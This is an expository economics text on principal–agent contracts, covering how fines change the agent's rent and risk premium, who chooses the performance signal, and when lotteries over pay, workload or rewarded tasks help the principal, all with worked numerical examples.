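Strict concavity also matters. If v is a straight line up to a payment of 10 and bends only above that, a gamble between 4 and 6 gives the agent the same expected utility as receiving its average for certain, so his pay can be random even when the profile is on the frontier. Below the frontier, his pay must still be random, and the gamble must include some payments above 10.

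## What changes when the principal may fine the agent

Without limited liability, payments can be negative, so the principal can fine the agent after a bad signal. An agent who refuses the job still gets 0. The utility function v is now defined for losses as well as gains. It is still increasing and concave, with v(0) = 0 and v(z)/z going to zero as z grows.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Babichenko and colleagues prove (as Theorem 5.1) that the same actions are implementable as before, but the agent's expected utility is always 0. If he is risk-neutral, his expected pay for action a is exactly c_a. If he is risk-averse, it can be anything from

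v⁻¹(c_a) to r_a − max{r_1 − v⁻¹(c_1), 0}

These are the same limits as with limited liability. Allowing fines doesn't change which actions are implementable, because that depends only on flat payments, which are never negative. But the region of implementable profiles shrinks to its bottom edge, where y = 0.

### A utility function for losses

The square root is not defined below zero, so the running example needs a different utility function:

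v(z) = 2√(1 + z) − 2 if z ≥ 0, and v(z) = z if z < 0

The two pieces meet at zero, where both have a slope of 1. To give the agent a utility of u, the principal has to pay him u + u²/4 if u is positive, and fine him −u if it is negative. The incomes and costs stay the same, which gives these values for a visible action:

| | Income | Cost to agent | Flat payment | Left for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
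| Action 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Action 2 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The agent's expected pay for action 2 can therefore be anything from 3 to 9.25.

### Why the agent gets no rent

Suppose the principal's best contract gave the agent an expected utility of y > 0. She could then lower his utility after every signal by y. For any action b, he would get

Σ f_j(b)(u_j − y) − c_b = Σ f_j(b)u_j − c_b − y

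The lower pay makes every action worse for the agent by the same amount, so his ranking of them does not change. The action he chose before now gives him a payoff of 0, so he is still willing to take the job. The principal pays less after every signal, so the original contract was not her best one.

This works only if some payment gives the agent each of the lower utilities. Because v is concave, it never rises above a line that touches it at zero, and because v is increasing, that line slopes upwards. His utility therefore falls without limit as the fine grows, so the principal can choose a payment that gives him any utility she wants. With limited liability, his utility from pay cannot go below 0, so she cannot lower it after a signal that already pays nothing. Kadan and Swinkels (2006), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, give the same argument in a footnote and point out that a minimum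 payment may rule it out.

Babichenko and colleagues instead subtract a small sum of money from every payment. That is equivalent if the agent is risk-neutral, but a risk-averse agent loses more utility from a deduction when his pay is low than when it is high, so the deduction can change his choice.

Suppose actions 1, 2 and 3 cost the agent 1, 2 and 3 and produce the high signal with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Action 3 brings in only 5, so the principal wants action 2. If she pays 11.25 after the high signal and 1.25 after the low one, the agent's utilities from pay are 5 and 1. All three actions then give him 1 after costs, and he breaks the tie in favour of action 2. If she deducts a cent from both payments, the gap between the two utilities rises above 4, and he strictly prefers action 3. If she instead lowers both utilities by 1, by paying 8 after the high signal and 0 after the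 low one, the gap stays at 4. The agent still takes action 2, and she saves 2.25 on average.

The theorem is still correct, because the argument in utilities proves the same step. The deduction is also harmless in the two-signal construction. There, every action that costs more than the wanted one has the same signal probabilities as the wanted one, so a wider gap gives the agent no reason to work harder than the principal wants.

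### How a fine replaces a rent

With a risk-neutral agent and q = 1, a less informative signal used to make the agent better off, because the principal had to offer him more for action 2. If she can fine him, she pays him 2 whatever the signal:

| p | Sure payment without fines | Agent's rent | Sure payment with fines | Fine after low signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
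| 4/5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 8/9 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

The table gives the smallest fine that works, which equals the rent the agent would get without fines. The gap between the two payments has to be the same with or without fines, but the principal can now create it by lowering the worse payment instead of raising the better one. An agent who takes action 2 never pays the fine.

The line of profiles from (8, 0) to (1, 7) therefore shrinks to the point (8, 0). The principal also no longer gives up on action 2 when p exceeds 8/9. If p = 0.99, she still pays 2 but threatens a fine of 98.

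If good work can also produce the low signal, an agent who works well sometimes has to pay a fine. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.49, the principal could pay him 52 after the high signal and fine him 48 after the low one. A risk-neutral agent would accept this, since he gets 2 on average, but he would need at least 48 to cover the fine.

An agent with limited savings falls between one who cannot be fined and one who can be fined any amount. Suppose p = 4/5 and q = 1, and he can lose at most 1. The gap must be 5, so the principal pays 4 and his rent is 2. Each additional unit he could lose reduces his rent by 1, until it reaches zero. The principal would therefore rather hire someone with savings than an equally good worker without any. The agent can also put up the money in advance as a bond, which he forfeits after a bad signal.

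Whether the principal may fine the agent also matters when the agent's job is to gather information. *Buying Opinions* (2022) shows that without limited liability, a principal can get a risk-neutral agent to learn as much as she wants without leaving him a rent, as long as what he learns never makes him completely certain. This is sometimes impossible if the final payment cannot fall below a set minimum.

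### Why the risk premium remains

Fines do not remove the cost of risk. With q = 1/2 and p = 1/4, the gap in utility must be at least 4, and the risk-averse agent needs an average utility of 2 from his pay. The principal meets both requirements most cheaply with utilities of 4 and 0, which means paying 8 or 0. Expected pay is 4 and its certainty equivalent is 3, so the risk premium is 1.

The principal could fine the agent 1 after the low signal, but she would then have to pay him 11.25 after the high one to keep his average utility at 2. This would raise her expected payment to 5.125, because the fine would make the gap between the two outcomes larger than it needs to be and she would have to compensate him for the extra risk.

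Signals that make the risk larger produce the other possible levels of expected pay. For an expected payment of s, the two-signal construction with y = 0 gives a payment of s(s − 2) after the high signal, with q = 1/(s − 2) and p = q/2:

| Expected pay | Payment after high signal | q | p | Risk premium | Left for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
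| 6 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 3 | 4 |
| 9.25 | 67.06 | 0.138 | 0.069 | 6.25 | 0.75 |

The agent's certainty equivalent is 3 in every row, which exactly compensates him for the work. Any expected pay above 3 is a risk premium, so he is no better off when his expected pay triples.

The principal pays nothing after the low signal in all four rows, although she may fine the agent. With these signals, the smallest gap between the two payments that makes him choose action 2 leaves him with a total utility of v(t_L), where t_L is the payment after the low signal. If t_L were negative, he would refuse the job, so the principal could include a fine only by making the gap larger than necessary. Babichenko and colleagues show that she could then move the two payments closer together, keeping their average the same, until the fine disappeared. The agent would be at least as well off and would still choose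 action 2.

### Separating rent from risk premium

As before, any expected pay above v⁻¹(c_a) consists of rent and a risk premium. The agent gets a rent when the principal cannot punish him enough, and a risk premium when his pay is uncertain. The next table shows the cheapest contract for action 2 with and without fines. In each row, q = 1/2 and the flat payment for the work is 3.

| p | Fines allowed | Payments | Expected pay | Rent | Risk premium |
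|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | 8 or 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 8 or 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | No | 11.25 or 0 | 5.63 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 9.56 or −0.5 | 4.53 | 0 | 1.53 |
| 0.375 | No | 24 or 0 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.375 | Yes | 15 or −2 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

When p = 0.3, fines remove the whole rent but hardly change the risk premium. When p = 0.375, they also change what the agent does. Without fines, action 2 would cost the principal 12 and bring in only 10, so she pays a flat 1.25 for action 1 and keeps 0.75. With fines, she induces action 2 and keeps 3.5. Fines can therefore change which action the principal chooses under a particular signal, even though the theorem guarantees that each implementable action remains implementable under some signal.

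### A minimum that the agent never receives

When p = 0.375, a ban on fines costs the principal 2.75. Someone who looked only at the agent's pay might miss this effect, because under the ban he always gets 1.25.

Kadan and Swinkels describe a similar case with a salesperson. Without a minimum on pay (limited liability), the best contract might require the salesperson to pay the firm $10,000 after a bad period. With the minimum, the firm may choose a contract that never pays less than $20,000, because it now wants a different level of effort. They show that when effort is continuous, this can happen only if the principal's profit without the minimum has more than one peak as a function of the effort she induces.

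If a minimum payment rules out the contract the principal would prefer for a given level of effort, the agent gets flat pay for results below a threshold and rewards only above it. For example, many salespeople get a base salary plus commission above a certain level of sales, and an author may get a non-refundable advance plus royalties.

The effect of a higher minimum wage then depends on whether the worker already gets a rent. If he doesn't, the firm offsets the increase by raising the sales threshold and offering a larger commission above it. He earns more when sales are low or very high, but less in between. If he already gets a rent, he earns more at every level of sales. Both results assume that his effort stays the same.

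### Rents that fines cannot remove

The proof that the agent gets no rent also requires that the principal can make every action less attractive by the same amount. Additive utility guarantees this, but without it the same reward can be worth more to the agent after some actions than after others.

Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026), in *Providing Certainty*, study a government that wants a firm to start research early. The government commits to how much of the product it will buy in different circumstances, but cannot make the order depend on when the firm invested. Starting early gives the firm a better chance of having a product to sell, so a large order is worth more to an early starter. Reducing the order to take away the firm's rent would also make waiting more attractive. The firm can therefore keep a rent even if limited liability does not bind. In a related example, the government offers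 a subsidy that is worth the same no matter when the firm invests, and the firm gets no rent.

How common such rents are matters for the theory of efficiency wages, which says that firms pay more than the market wage so that workers are afraid to lose their jobs. *Efficiency wages and executive compensation* (Krulce, 1992) questions this explanation because it requires the best contract to leave the worker a rent. The paper allows more general utility functions than the additive one, but assumes that the agent's utility can fall without limit. If the agent has a finite list of actions, he can get a rent only if he is indifferent between the wanted action and both an easier and a harder one. The principal then has to stop him from working too hard as well as from shirking. For every combination of parameters that Krulce tried, the agent got no rent in more than 96% of simulations with random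 signal probabilities.

Krulce concludes that firms could generally motivate executives without paying them more than they need to accept the job. Kadan and Swinkels consider such excess pay, or rent, realistic for many chief executives, who may earn hundreds of millions if the firm does well but would rarely have to pay a similar amount if it does badly. In their model, the minimum payment still gives the agent finite utility, so the firm may be unable to punish failure enough to remove the rent.

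## Who chooses the signal, and what they would choose

With limited liability and v(z) = √z, the outcome of the running example can lie anywhere in the curved triangle with corners (6, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), depending on the signal. In practice, somebody has to choose that signal, and different parties would choose different ones because they want different things. A board may decide how to measure a chief executive's performance, a footballer may negotiate over which statistics count towards his bonus, and an employer may pay for closer monitoring.

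### A planner who cares about both parties

Lin and Zhang call the outsider who chooses the information structure a social planner. One of their examples is a board of directors that stands between shareholders and managers. The planner finds the best implementable profile, then uses the two-signal construction to produce it.

The planner may want to maximise the sum of the two parties' utilities x + y, the product xy, or the utility of the worse-off party. The product increases with each party's utility and, for a given sum, is larger when the split is more equal, so it is a compromise between the other two goals.

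In the running example, the best profile for each goal lies on the frontier of action 2, where y = √(10 − x) − 2 and x is between 1 and 6. Along this curve, an increase in x lowers y by at most a quarter of that increase, so the sum is highest at (6, 0). The product x(√(10 − x) − 2) is highest where its derivative is zero. With w = √(10 − x), this condition becomes 3w² − 4w − 10 = 0, which gives w ≈ 2.61 and a profile of about (3.19, 0.61). The worse-off party does best where the two utilities are equal. Solving x = √(10 − x) − 2 gives x = 1, so the profile is (1, 1).

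| Goal | Profile | Sure payment | p, with q = 1 | Profile if the agent's utility counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (6, 0) | 4 | 0.50 | (1, 1) |
| Product | (3.19, 0.61) | 6.81 | 0.62 | (3.19, 0.61) |
| Worse-off party | (1, 1) | 9 | 0.67 | (4.16, 0.42) |

The last column is in the original units, which matter because the scale of v is arbitrary. Multiplying the agent's utility by ten moves the point that maximizes the sum from one end of the frontier to the other, and it moves the point selected under the worse-off rule in the opposite direction. Only the point that maximizes the product is the same on every scale.

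These solutions use r_1 − v⁻¹(c_1) as the principal's lower limit. Some of Lin and Zhang's formulas for a risk-averse agent use r_1 − c_1 instead, but both expressions equal 1 here.

At (1, 1), the principal is indifferent between actions 1 and 2, so a cautious planner would set p slightly below 2/3. If p = 0.66, the principal pays 8.65 for action 2 and strictly prefers it, and the profile is (1.35, 0.94).

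### Why the planner avoids random pay

Each of these planners gives the agent a sure payment. One signal, for example, leads to the random 16-or-0 contract and the profile (2, 0). With q = 1 and p = 0.65 instead, the principal would pay a sure 8. Her utility would still be 2, and the agent's would rise from 0 to 0.83. The same kind of replacement works for every implementable profile below a frontier. It leaves x unchanged and raises y, so neither party falls below the lower limit. If v is strictly concave, any planner who prefers a higher y for the same x will therefore choose a signal that makes pay certain.

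A planner who cares only about equality might choose a profile that leaves both parties worse off. Under Lin and Zhang's fourth goal, a profile is better the smaller (x − y)² is. Suppose action 1 brings in 0.5 instead of 2, so that the principal's lower limit is 0. The profile (0.5, 0.5) can then be implemented with a payment of either 14.44 or nothing. Under this goal it is as good as (1, 1), although it gives both parties half as much.

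The goal can also affect which action the agent takes. Suppose he can again take action 3, which brings in 24 and costs him 4. The sum is now highest at (8, 0), with action 3. But the product reaches 1.94 with action 2 and at most 1.89 with action 3, and the worse-off rule also selects action 2. Lin and Zhang show that if the agent is risk-neutral, all three goals lead to the action with the largest r_a − c_a, which is action 3 here.

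With three actions, a planner can sometimes gain by tossing a coin to choose between two signals before the principal writes the contract. Suppose one signal leads to a sure payment of 16 for action 3 and the profile (8, 0), and the other leads to a sure payment of 9 for action 2 and the profile (1, 1). The expected utilities before the toss are 4.5 and 0.5, and their product is 2.25 instead of 1.94. Each contract pays a sure amount, but the agent's pay depends on the toss. The toss helps because the set of profiles isn't convex, which is also why ex ante lotteries over contracts help.

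### An agent who chooses how to be judged

If the agent could choose any signal of his action in the running example, he would choose one that leads to (1, 1). He would make the signal just informative enough for the principal to still want action 2, so she has to pay as much as she is willing to.

Mahzoon and colleagues study a risk-neutral agent with less freedom. Nature determines how his effort affects a performance measure, such as output, and he can only choose a possibly noisy report of that measure. The principal then offers a contract based on the report.

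In the simplest case, output is worth 1 or 0. High effort always succeeds, and low effort succeeds with probability p. Suppose p = 0.5 and high effort costs the agent 0.2. If the principal sees the output, she has to pay 0.4 for success to induce high effort, because low effort would still earn the agent half the payment on average. She keeps 0.6, and he keeps 0.2 after the cost of effort.

Now suppose the agent chooses a report that describes a failure as a success 20% of the time. An agent who makes little effort gets a good report with probability 0.6, so the principal has to pay 0.5 to get high effort. She keeps 0.5, the same as she would get from low effort without paying anything. The agent keeps 0.3, the entire gain from his extra effort.

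This works only if the cost of high effort is at most (1 − p)², or 0.25 here. If it is 0.3, high effort is still efficient, but the principal would have to pay 0.6 even with an accurate report, so she prefers low effort. Adding noise would only raise the required payment, and the agent cannot make the report more informative about his effort than the performance measure is.

Another example in the paper has three levels of output and effort:

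| | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Average output | Cost to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Medium effort | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.40 | 0.1 |
| High effort | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 0.3 |

A principal who sees the output asks for medium effort, even though high effort is efficient. Medium effort costs her an average of 0.15 and leaves her 1.25, while high effort would cost her about 0.49 and leave her 1.16. The agent ends up with 0.05.

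He can do much better with a signal that is high after an output of 0 or 2, and after 12.4% of outputs of 1. Low and medium effort then produce the high signal with the same probability, 0.56, so no contract can get the agent to choose medium effort. High effort produces it with probability 0.87. To get high effort, the principal pays 0.98 after the high signal, or 0.85 on average. She keeps 0.80, the same as from low effort, and the agent keeps 0.55.

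Mahzoon and colleagues give a general test for whether the agent can take the whole surplus. For each performance result, they calculate how much less likely it is under each alternative effort than under the desired effort. This gives each result a list of numbers, one per alternative effort. A noisy report can produce any weighted average of these lists, as long as the averages themselves average to zero across all reports. The agent can take the whole surplus if one particular list is among the possible averages.

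Their proof that two signals are enough relies on risk neutrality. Suppose the principal's best contract pays 6, 3 or 0 after three different signals. The agent can replace these with a high signal, for which the principal pays 6, and a low signal, for which she pays 0. The high signal always appears in the first case, half the time in the second and never in the third. The agent's average pay from each level of effort stays the same, and the coarser information gives the principal no new way to induce a different effort. But this turns a sure 3 into a gamble between 6 and 0, which a risk-averse agent would dislike.

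If performance is a continuous number, the agent's best signal often shows only whether performance passed a threshold, such as a sales target. Mahzoon and colleagues suggest this may explain why real contracts are so coarse. They also apply the model to executive pay, where Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argue that chief executives and boards trade favours at shareholders' expense. In the model, an executive who can take the whole surplus wants it as large as possible, so he chooses the efficient effort.

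A risk-averse agent might not choose a signal that leads to the action a principal would ask for if she could see what he does. In the running example with three actions, she would ask for action 3. The agent would choose a signal that leads to action 2, which gives him 1, because action 3 could give him at most 0.80.

### A principal who chooses how closely to look

A principal who can choose any signal for free gets (6, 0). With q = 1, any p up to 1/2 lets her get action 2 for 4, the least the agent will accept for it, so she gains nothing from seeing the action perfectly (p = 0).

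A principal who has to choose between imperfect signals needs a way to compare them. Gjesdal, and also Grossman and Hart, showed that Blackwell's ranking, which places a signal above any noisier version of it, holds for every risk-neutral principal (Xie 2015, *Information, Risk Sharing and Incentives in Agency Problems*). But it leaves many pairs of signals unranked.

In 1995, Son Ku Kim found a way to rank more signals. His criterion depends only on the likelihood ratio f_a/f at the effort the principal wants. One signal is better than another if its ratio is a mean-preserving spread of the other's, meaning that it has the same average but varies more widely. Ian Jewitt later proved that when the first-order approach is valid, this condition is also necessary for all risk-neutral principals to prefer the signal.

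Suppose the principal wants effort a = 1/2 and can use either a sales report, which is good with probability a, or a customer survey, which is good with probability 1.2a − 0.4a². At that effort, each is good half the time. Adding noise to the sales report would give a probability linear in a, so the survey is not a noisy version of the report. Near a = 1/2, an extra 0.01 of effort raises the chance of a good report by 0.01 and of a good survey by only 0.008. The likelihood ratio is 2 for a good report and −2 for a bad one, compared with 1.6 and −1.6 for the survey, so the report is the better signal by Kim's criterion.

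The optimal payments can be calculated if v(z) = √z, effort a lowers the agent's utility by a², and he needs an average utility of 1 from his pay. The principal then pays either 2.25 or 0.25 with the sales report, and either 2.64 or 0.14 with the survey. The risk premium is 0.25 with the report and 0.39 with the survey.

These rankings assume a risk-neutral principal. A risk-averse principal who cannot base pay on her income also wants a signal that is informative about that income, so that she can share the risk with the agent. Xie points out that such a signal can be valuable even if it adds no information about effort. In many medical malpractice cases, for example, the client pays a lawyer according to both the hours worked and the outcome.

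The principal can also choose random pay herself when information is expensive. Mahzoon and colleagues describe a 2020 model by George Georgiadis and Balázs Szentes in which the principal can watch a risk-averse agent for as long as she likes, at a constant cost per unit of information. Her best policy is to keep watching until the evidence reaches one of two thresholds, one in the agent's favour and one against him. Because she stops before she is certain, an agent who works well can still end up at the unfavourable threshold.

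### When a better signal weakens effort

A more precise signal doesn't always make the agent work harder. *Does improved information improve incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) studies a risk-neutral agent with limited liability whose pay cannot rise faster than output. The best contract pays nothing until output reaches a target, then pays the agent everything above it, like a call option.

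In one of their examples, output is effort plus noise, and the noise is equally likely to take any value in a range around zero. The next table assumes that effort e costs the agent e²/2. The last column keeps the contract fixed when the noise shrinks.

| Range of noise | Target | Effort | Smaller range | Effort with the same target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | ±1.67 | 0.18 |
| ±0.67 | 0.42 | 0.75 | ±0.63 | 0.83 |

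In the first row, output averages only 0.25, so the agent needs luck to reach the target of 1.25. When the noise shrinks, he is less likely to get that lucky, and extra effort is less likely to get him to the target. In the second row, he normally beats the target and misses it only through bad luck. Less noise makes those misses rarer, so he has more reason to work.

The principal can respond by changing the target. In the first row, she lowers it to 0.97, effort rises to 0.30, and her profit increases from 0.125 to 0.15. Chaigneau and colleagues show that she can never lose overall from a more precise signal, because she could add the noise back herself. But the gain may be too small to justify the cost of the extra precision. They find similar effects with a risk-averse agent, because the flat pay below the target comes from limited liability.

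If the principal can change the signal's precision after the agent has worked, his effort no longer depends on the precision she announced, and she considers only how much precision saves her in pay. Even if she can commit in advance, she may choose more precision than is best for them jointly. Chaigneau and colleagues therefore warn that rules requiring more disclosure could make matters worse.

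### Limits on the choice of signal

The main objection is that real signals are hard to design. A planner who wants the largest product needs a test that good work always passes and easy work passes 62% of the time, and few employers could find one.

Such limits can make pay random again. Suppose the planner can use only two signals, and good work produces the low signal at least 20% of the time, so q cannot exceed 0.8. The product is then highest at about (2.62, 0.43), with p = 0.47. The principal pays 9.23 or nothing, and a fifth of the average payment is a risk premium. The planner would still prefer no risk, but no available signal can remove it.

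The 2024 version of Babichenko and colleagues' paper studies a different limit on the signals. Signals and actions are both numbered from 1 to n, and action a can produce only signals from a − d to a + d. The principal sees the action if d = 0, and any information structure is possible if d = n − 1. They prove that an action is implementable if and only if every group of 2d + 1 consecutive actions contains one whose welfare is no higher than that action's. For a risk-neutral agent, the welfare of action a is r_a − c_a.

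To see why this is necessary, suppose higher-numbered actions cost more. The principal can pay a fixed sum after signal j and every higher signal. An action below j − d never earns this sum, and action j + d always does. So as she raises the sum from zero, the first action to become worthwhile for the agent must lie between j − d and j + d. The agent just covers his cost, so she keeps all the welfare from that action. She can secure at least the lowest welfare in the group this way, so she will not induce an action that produces less.

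Suppose five actions have welfare of 3, 8, 5, 6 and 2:

| d | Implementable actions | Lowest implementable welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

If d = 1, the group of actions with welfare of 8, 5 and 6 guarantees the principal at least 5. If d = 2, the only group of five actions includes action 5, whose welfare is 2, but she can still get 3 by paying a flat sum for action 1. A less accurate signal therefore makes less efficient actions possible and gives a planner more outcomes to choose from.

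Without limits on the signal, the two-signal construction quickly gives a suitable table. But Babichenko and colleagues prove that if there are caps on how likely an action can make each signal, deciding whether a given action is implementable is NP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

### The parallel with price discrimination

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris's result about monopoly pricing also assumes complete freedom to design information. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and half of the customers value it at 1 and half at 4. A seller who sets a single price charges 4 and earns an average of 2 per customer. The customers gain nothing, and half of them don't buy.

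Now suppose the seller can divide the customers into two groups. One contains everyone who values the product at 1 and a third of those who value it at 4. In this group, charging 1 earns as much as charging 4, so the seller is willing to charge 1. She charges 4 in the other group. Her average profit is still 2, but everyone buys, and the customers gain 0.5 on average. This outcome corresponds to the profile (1, 1), in which the principal gets only what she could earn without a useful signal and the agent gets the rest.

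In both problems, the information groups different cases together, putting customers with different values in the same group and actions with different costs in the same row of the table. But Babichenko and colleagues note that the seller starts with a known distribution of customers, while the agent's actions have no such distribution.

The two problems also differ in how potential gains are lost. In pricing, total gains fall when some customers do not buy, and varying the number of lost sales can produce every division between the limits. A risk-averse agent's risk premium likewise reduces the gains. Nothing reduces them when the agent is risk-neutral, so his profiles stay on lines.

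## Random contracts when the agent's type or options are unknown

If the principal can't see the agent's action but knows his costs and tastes, and his utility is additive and concave, a pure lottery after he acts only raises her costs. But such a lottery can save her money if she doesn't know what kind of agent she is hiring, even if she can see everything he does.

### A lottery that sorts agents

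Suppose the principal can see whether an agent does a job, but only the agent knows which of two types he is. A type L agent is risk-neutral. He gets utility t from pay of t, and the job lowers his utility by 4. A type H agent gets utility √t from pay of t, and the job lowers his utility by 1. Type L therefore needs a sure payment of 4, and type H needs only 1.

Economists call this problem adverse selection. The principal can offer a menu of contracts and let each agent choose, but if the menu contains only sure payments, everyone picks the largest. To hire both types, she has to pay everyone 4, which is 3 more than type H needs.

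Now suppose the menu offers a choice between a sure 1 and a lottery that pays 16 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Type L chooses the lottery because it pays 4 on average. Type H gets an average utility of (1/4) × 4 = 1 from the lottery, the same as from a sure 1, so he is willing to take the sure payment. Each type now gets only as much as he needs to accept the job, so H no longer earns a rent. The lottery carries no risk premium because the agent who takes it doesn't mind risk.

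A smaller prize removes only part of the rent:

| L's prize | Probability | L's average pay | H's sure pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |

The lottery can also change who gets hired. Suppose the job brings in 6 and half of the agents are type H. If the principal pays everyone 4, she keeps 2 per agent. If she offers 1, type L refuses, and she keeps 5 from each type H agent, an average of 2.5 across all agents. With sure pay, she therefore hires only type H. With the lottery on the menu, she hires everyone for an average of 2.5 and keeps 3.5 per agent.

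The principal must draw the lottery after the agent has chosen from the menu. If type H could see the result first, he would take the lottery whenever it paid 16. Arnott and Stiglitz prove more generally that an insurer facing two risk groups does at least as well by drawing after the client chooses a policy as by drawing before.

### When both types dislike risk

If type L is risk-averse too, the principal has to pay him a risk premium, so she has to weigh this cost against the rent she saves on type H. Suppose L's utility from pay is t^(3/4), and he still needs a sure 4 to accept the job. Suppose also that the job is valuable enough for the principal to want both types. Her best menu depends on how many agents are type H:

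| Share of type H | L's lottery | L's average pay | H's sure pay | Average over all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | 4 for certain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 40% | 5.87 with probability 3/4 | 4.40 | 3.30 | 3.96 |
| 50% | 10.08 with probability 1/2 | 5.04 | 2.52 | 3.78 |
| 60% | 17.31 with probability 1/3 | 5.77 | 1.92 | 3.46 |

When few agents are type H, the lottery saves too little rent to justify the risk premium. As their share grows, the principal makes L's pay riskier and gives H less.

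Gauthier and Laroque (2014), in *On the value of randomization*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for a small lottery to improve on a contract that is the best sure contract in its neighbourhood, together with a way to construct the lottery. Pratt's approximation shows what such a condition looks like here. Let A_L and A_H be the two types' coefficients of absolute risk aversion at a payment of 4, and let h be the share of type H. If L's pay has a small variance σ², the principal has to raise his average pay by about ½A_Lσ². The gamble is then worth about ½(A_H − A_L)σ² less to type H than a sure 4, so she can cut his pay by that amount. She gains if

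h(A_H − A_L) > (1 − h)A_L, or hA_H > A_L

Here A_H = 1/8 and A_L = 1/16, so a small gamble helps only if more than half of the agents are type H. But in the table, a lottery already helps when 40% are type H. That lottery is large, since it pays nothing a quarter of the time, and a local condition covers only small gambles.

### Differences in risk and differences in taste

The lottery sorts agents only because they value it differently. If both types had utility √t and differed only in the cost of the job, any lottery would have the same certainty equivalent for both, and the principal would do better to pay that amount for certain.

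Arnott and Stiglitz prove that an insurer with high-risk and low-risk clients never gains by making the low-risk policy random if the two groups differ only in how likely they are to have an accident (Proposition 10). With sure policies, the insurer gives low-risk clients less cover than they would like, so that high-risk clients won't choose the cheaper low-risk policy. A random low-risk policy might also deter high-risk clients and allow more cover on average, but in this case sure amounts deter them equally well.

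If clients also differ in risk aversion, the insurer can gain from a lottery. It gains if high-risk clients are sufficiently risk-averse, holding everything else constant (Proposition 11). An extremely risk-averse client judges a policy almost entirely by its worst outcome, which the lottery makes worse. The insurer also gains if low-risk clients are close enough to risk-neutral, because it then has to pay them very little for the extra risk (Proposition 12). Type L in the first example is the extreme case, since it is exactly risk-neutral.

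Arnott and Stiglitz note that a lottery never helps if high-risk clients are less risk-averse than low-risk clients. High-risk clients would then prefer a random low-risk policy to the certain policy that low-risk clients value equally, so the lottery would attract the people it is supposed to deter. Randomising the high-risk policy is also pointless, since low-risk clients don't want it anyway.

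### Lotteries over the amount of work

The principal can also randomise how much work she asks for. *Deterministic versus Stochastic Mechanisms in Principal–Agent Models* (Strausz, 2004) studies agents who are risk-neutral about money but may dislike uncertainty about their workload. Random pay does not help the principal in this model, but a random workload can.

In Strausz's example, the principal can see the amount of work x, but not which of two equally common types the agent is. The less efficient type's cost is x². The more efficient type's cost is x²/2 up to x = 2 and 2x − 2 beyond that. A unit of work is worth 10 to the principal if the less efficient type does it and 1 if the more efficient type does. If she knew the agent's type, she would ask for 5 units from the less efficient type and 1 from the more efficient type.

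Sure contracts cannot give the more efficient type less work than the other type. Extra work is less of a burden to him, so he would accept any offer of more pay for more work that the other type would accept. The principal's best sure contract requires 2.75 units from both types and pays 7.56, which leaves her 7.56 on average too. Economists call it bunching when different types get the same contract.

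The principal can do slightly better by paying the more efficient type 7.44 and tossing a coin to decide whether he does 2 units or 3.33. On average he does 2.67 units, less than the other type's 2.75. The risk doesn't raise his expected cost, because his cost is linear in this range, but it deters the less efficient type, whose cost rises ever more steeply. The principal now keeps 7.58 on average. With larger gambles she can get as close as she likes to 8.25.

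Several textbooks had claimed that lotteries could not help if the more efficient type's utility is less concave in x, a condition this example meets. Strausz replaces that condition with the requirement that the best sure contracts involve no bunching. The proof considers only each type's temptation to imitate the next less efficient type. The principal's profit is then a sum with one term per type, and each term is the average of some function of that type's workload. No lottery can make an average larger than the function's maximum, so a sure workload is best for each type. If these workloads rise with efficiency, no type gains from any other imitation, and the sure contracts solve the full problem.

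Most applications involve no bunching, so the result justifies the usual practice of ignoring lotteries in models of this kind. But the result assumes utility is linear in money, so it doesn't apply to the example with types L and H.

### Hiding which task will count

In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued for keeping civil service exam questions secret so that candidates would study the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse the same idea in a model with two tasks. Some agents find task 1 easier and others task 2, and only the agent knows which type he is. Effort on the harder task costs him λ times as much as effort on the easier one. The principal wants him to work on both. She sees a noisy measure of his performance on each task, and his pay has to be linear in these measures.

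If the principal rewards both tasks equally, every agent works only on his easier task. To get an agent to work on both, she has to pay λ times as much for the harder one. But the contract that works for one type is even more attractive to the other, who finds the better-paid task easy and puts all his effort into it. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of transparent linear contracts can get both types to work on both tasks.

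Suppose instead that the principal tosses a coin to decide which task to reward, and the agent doesn't know the result while he works. In the simplest version, she pays β per unit of performance on the chosen task and nothing for the other. Let a be his effort on the easier task and b his effort on the harder one. If a is larger than b, he earns less when the harder task is chosen, so extra money is worth more to him then. Working more on the harder task therefore partly insures him against the toss.

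Ederer and colleagues assume constant absolute risk aversion r. The agent's marginal utility of money is then e^(rβ(a − b)) times as high when the harder task counts. If he works on both tasks, this must equal the ratio of their costs:

e^(rβ(a − b)) = λ, or a − b = ln λ/(rβ)

The more risk-averse he is, the more evenly he divides his effort. A risk-neutral agent would work only on the easier task.

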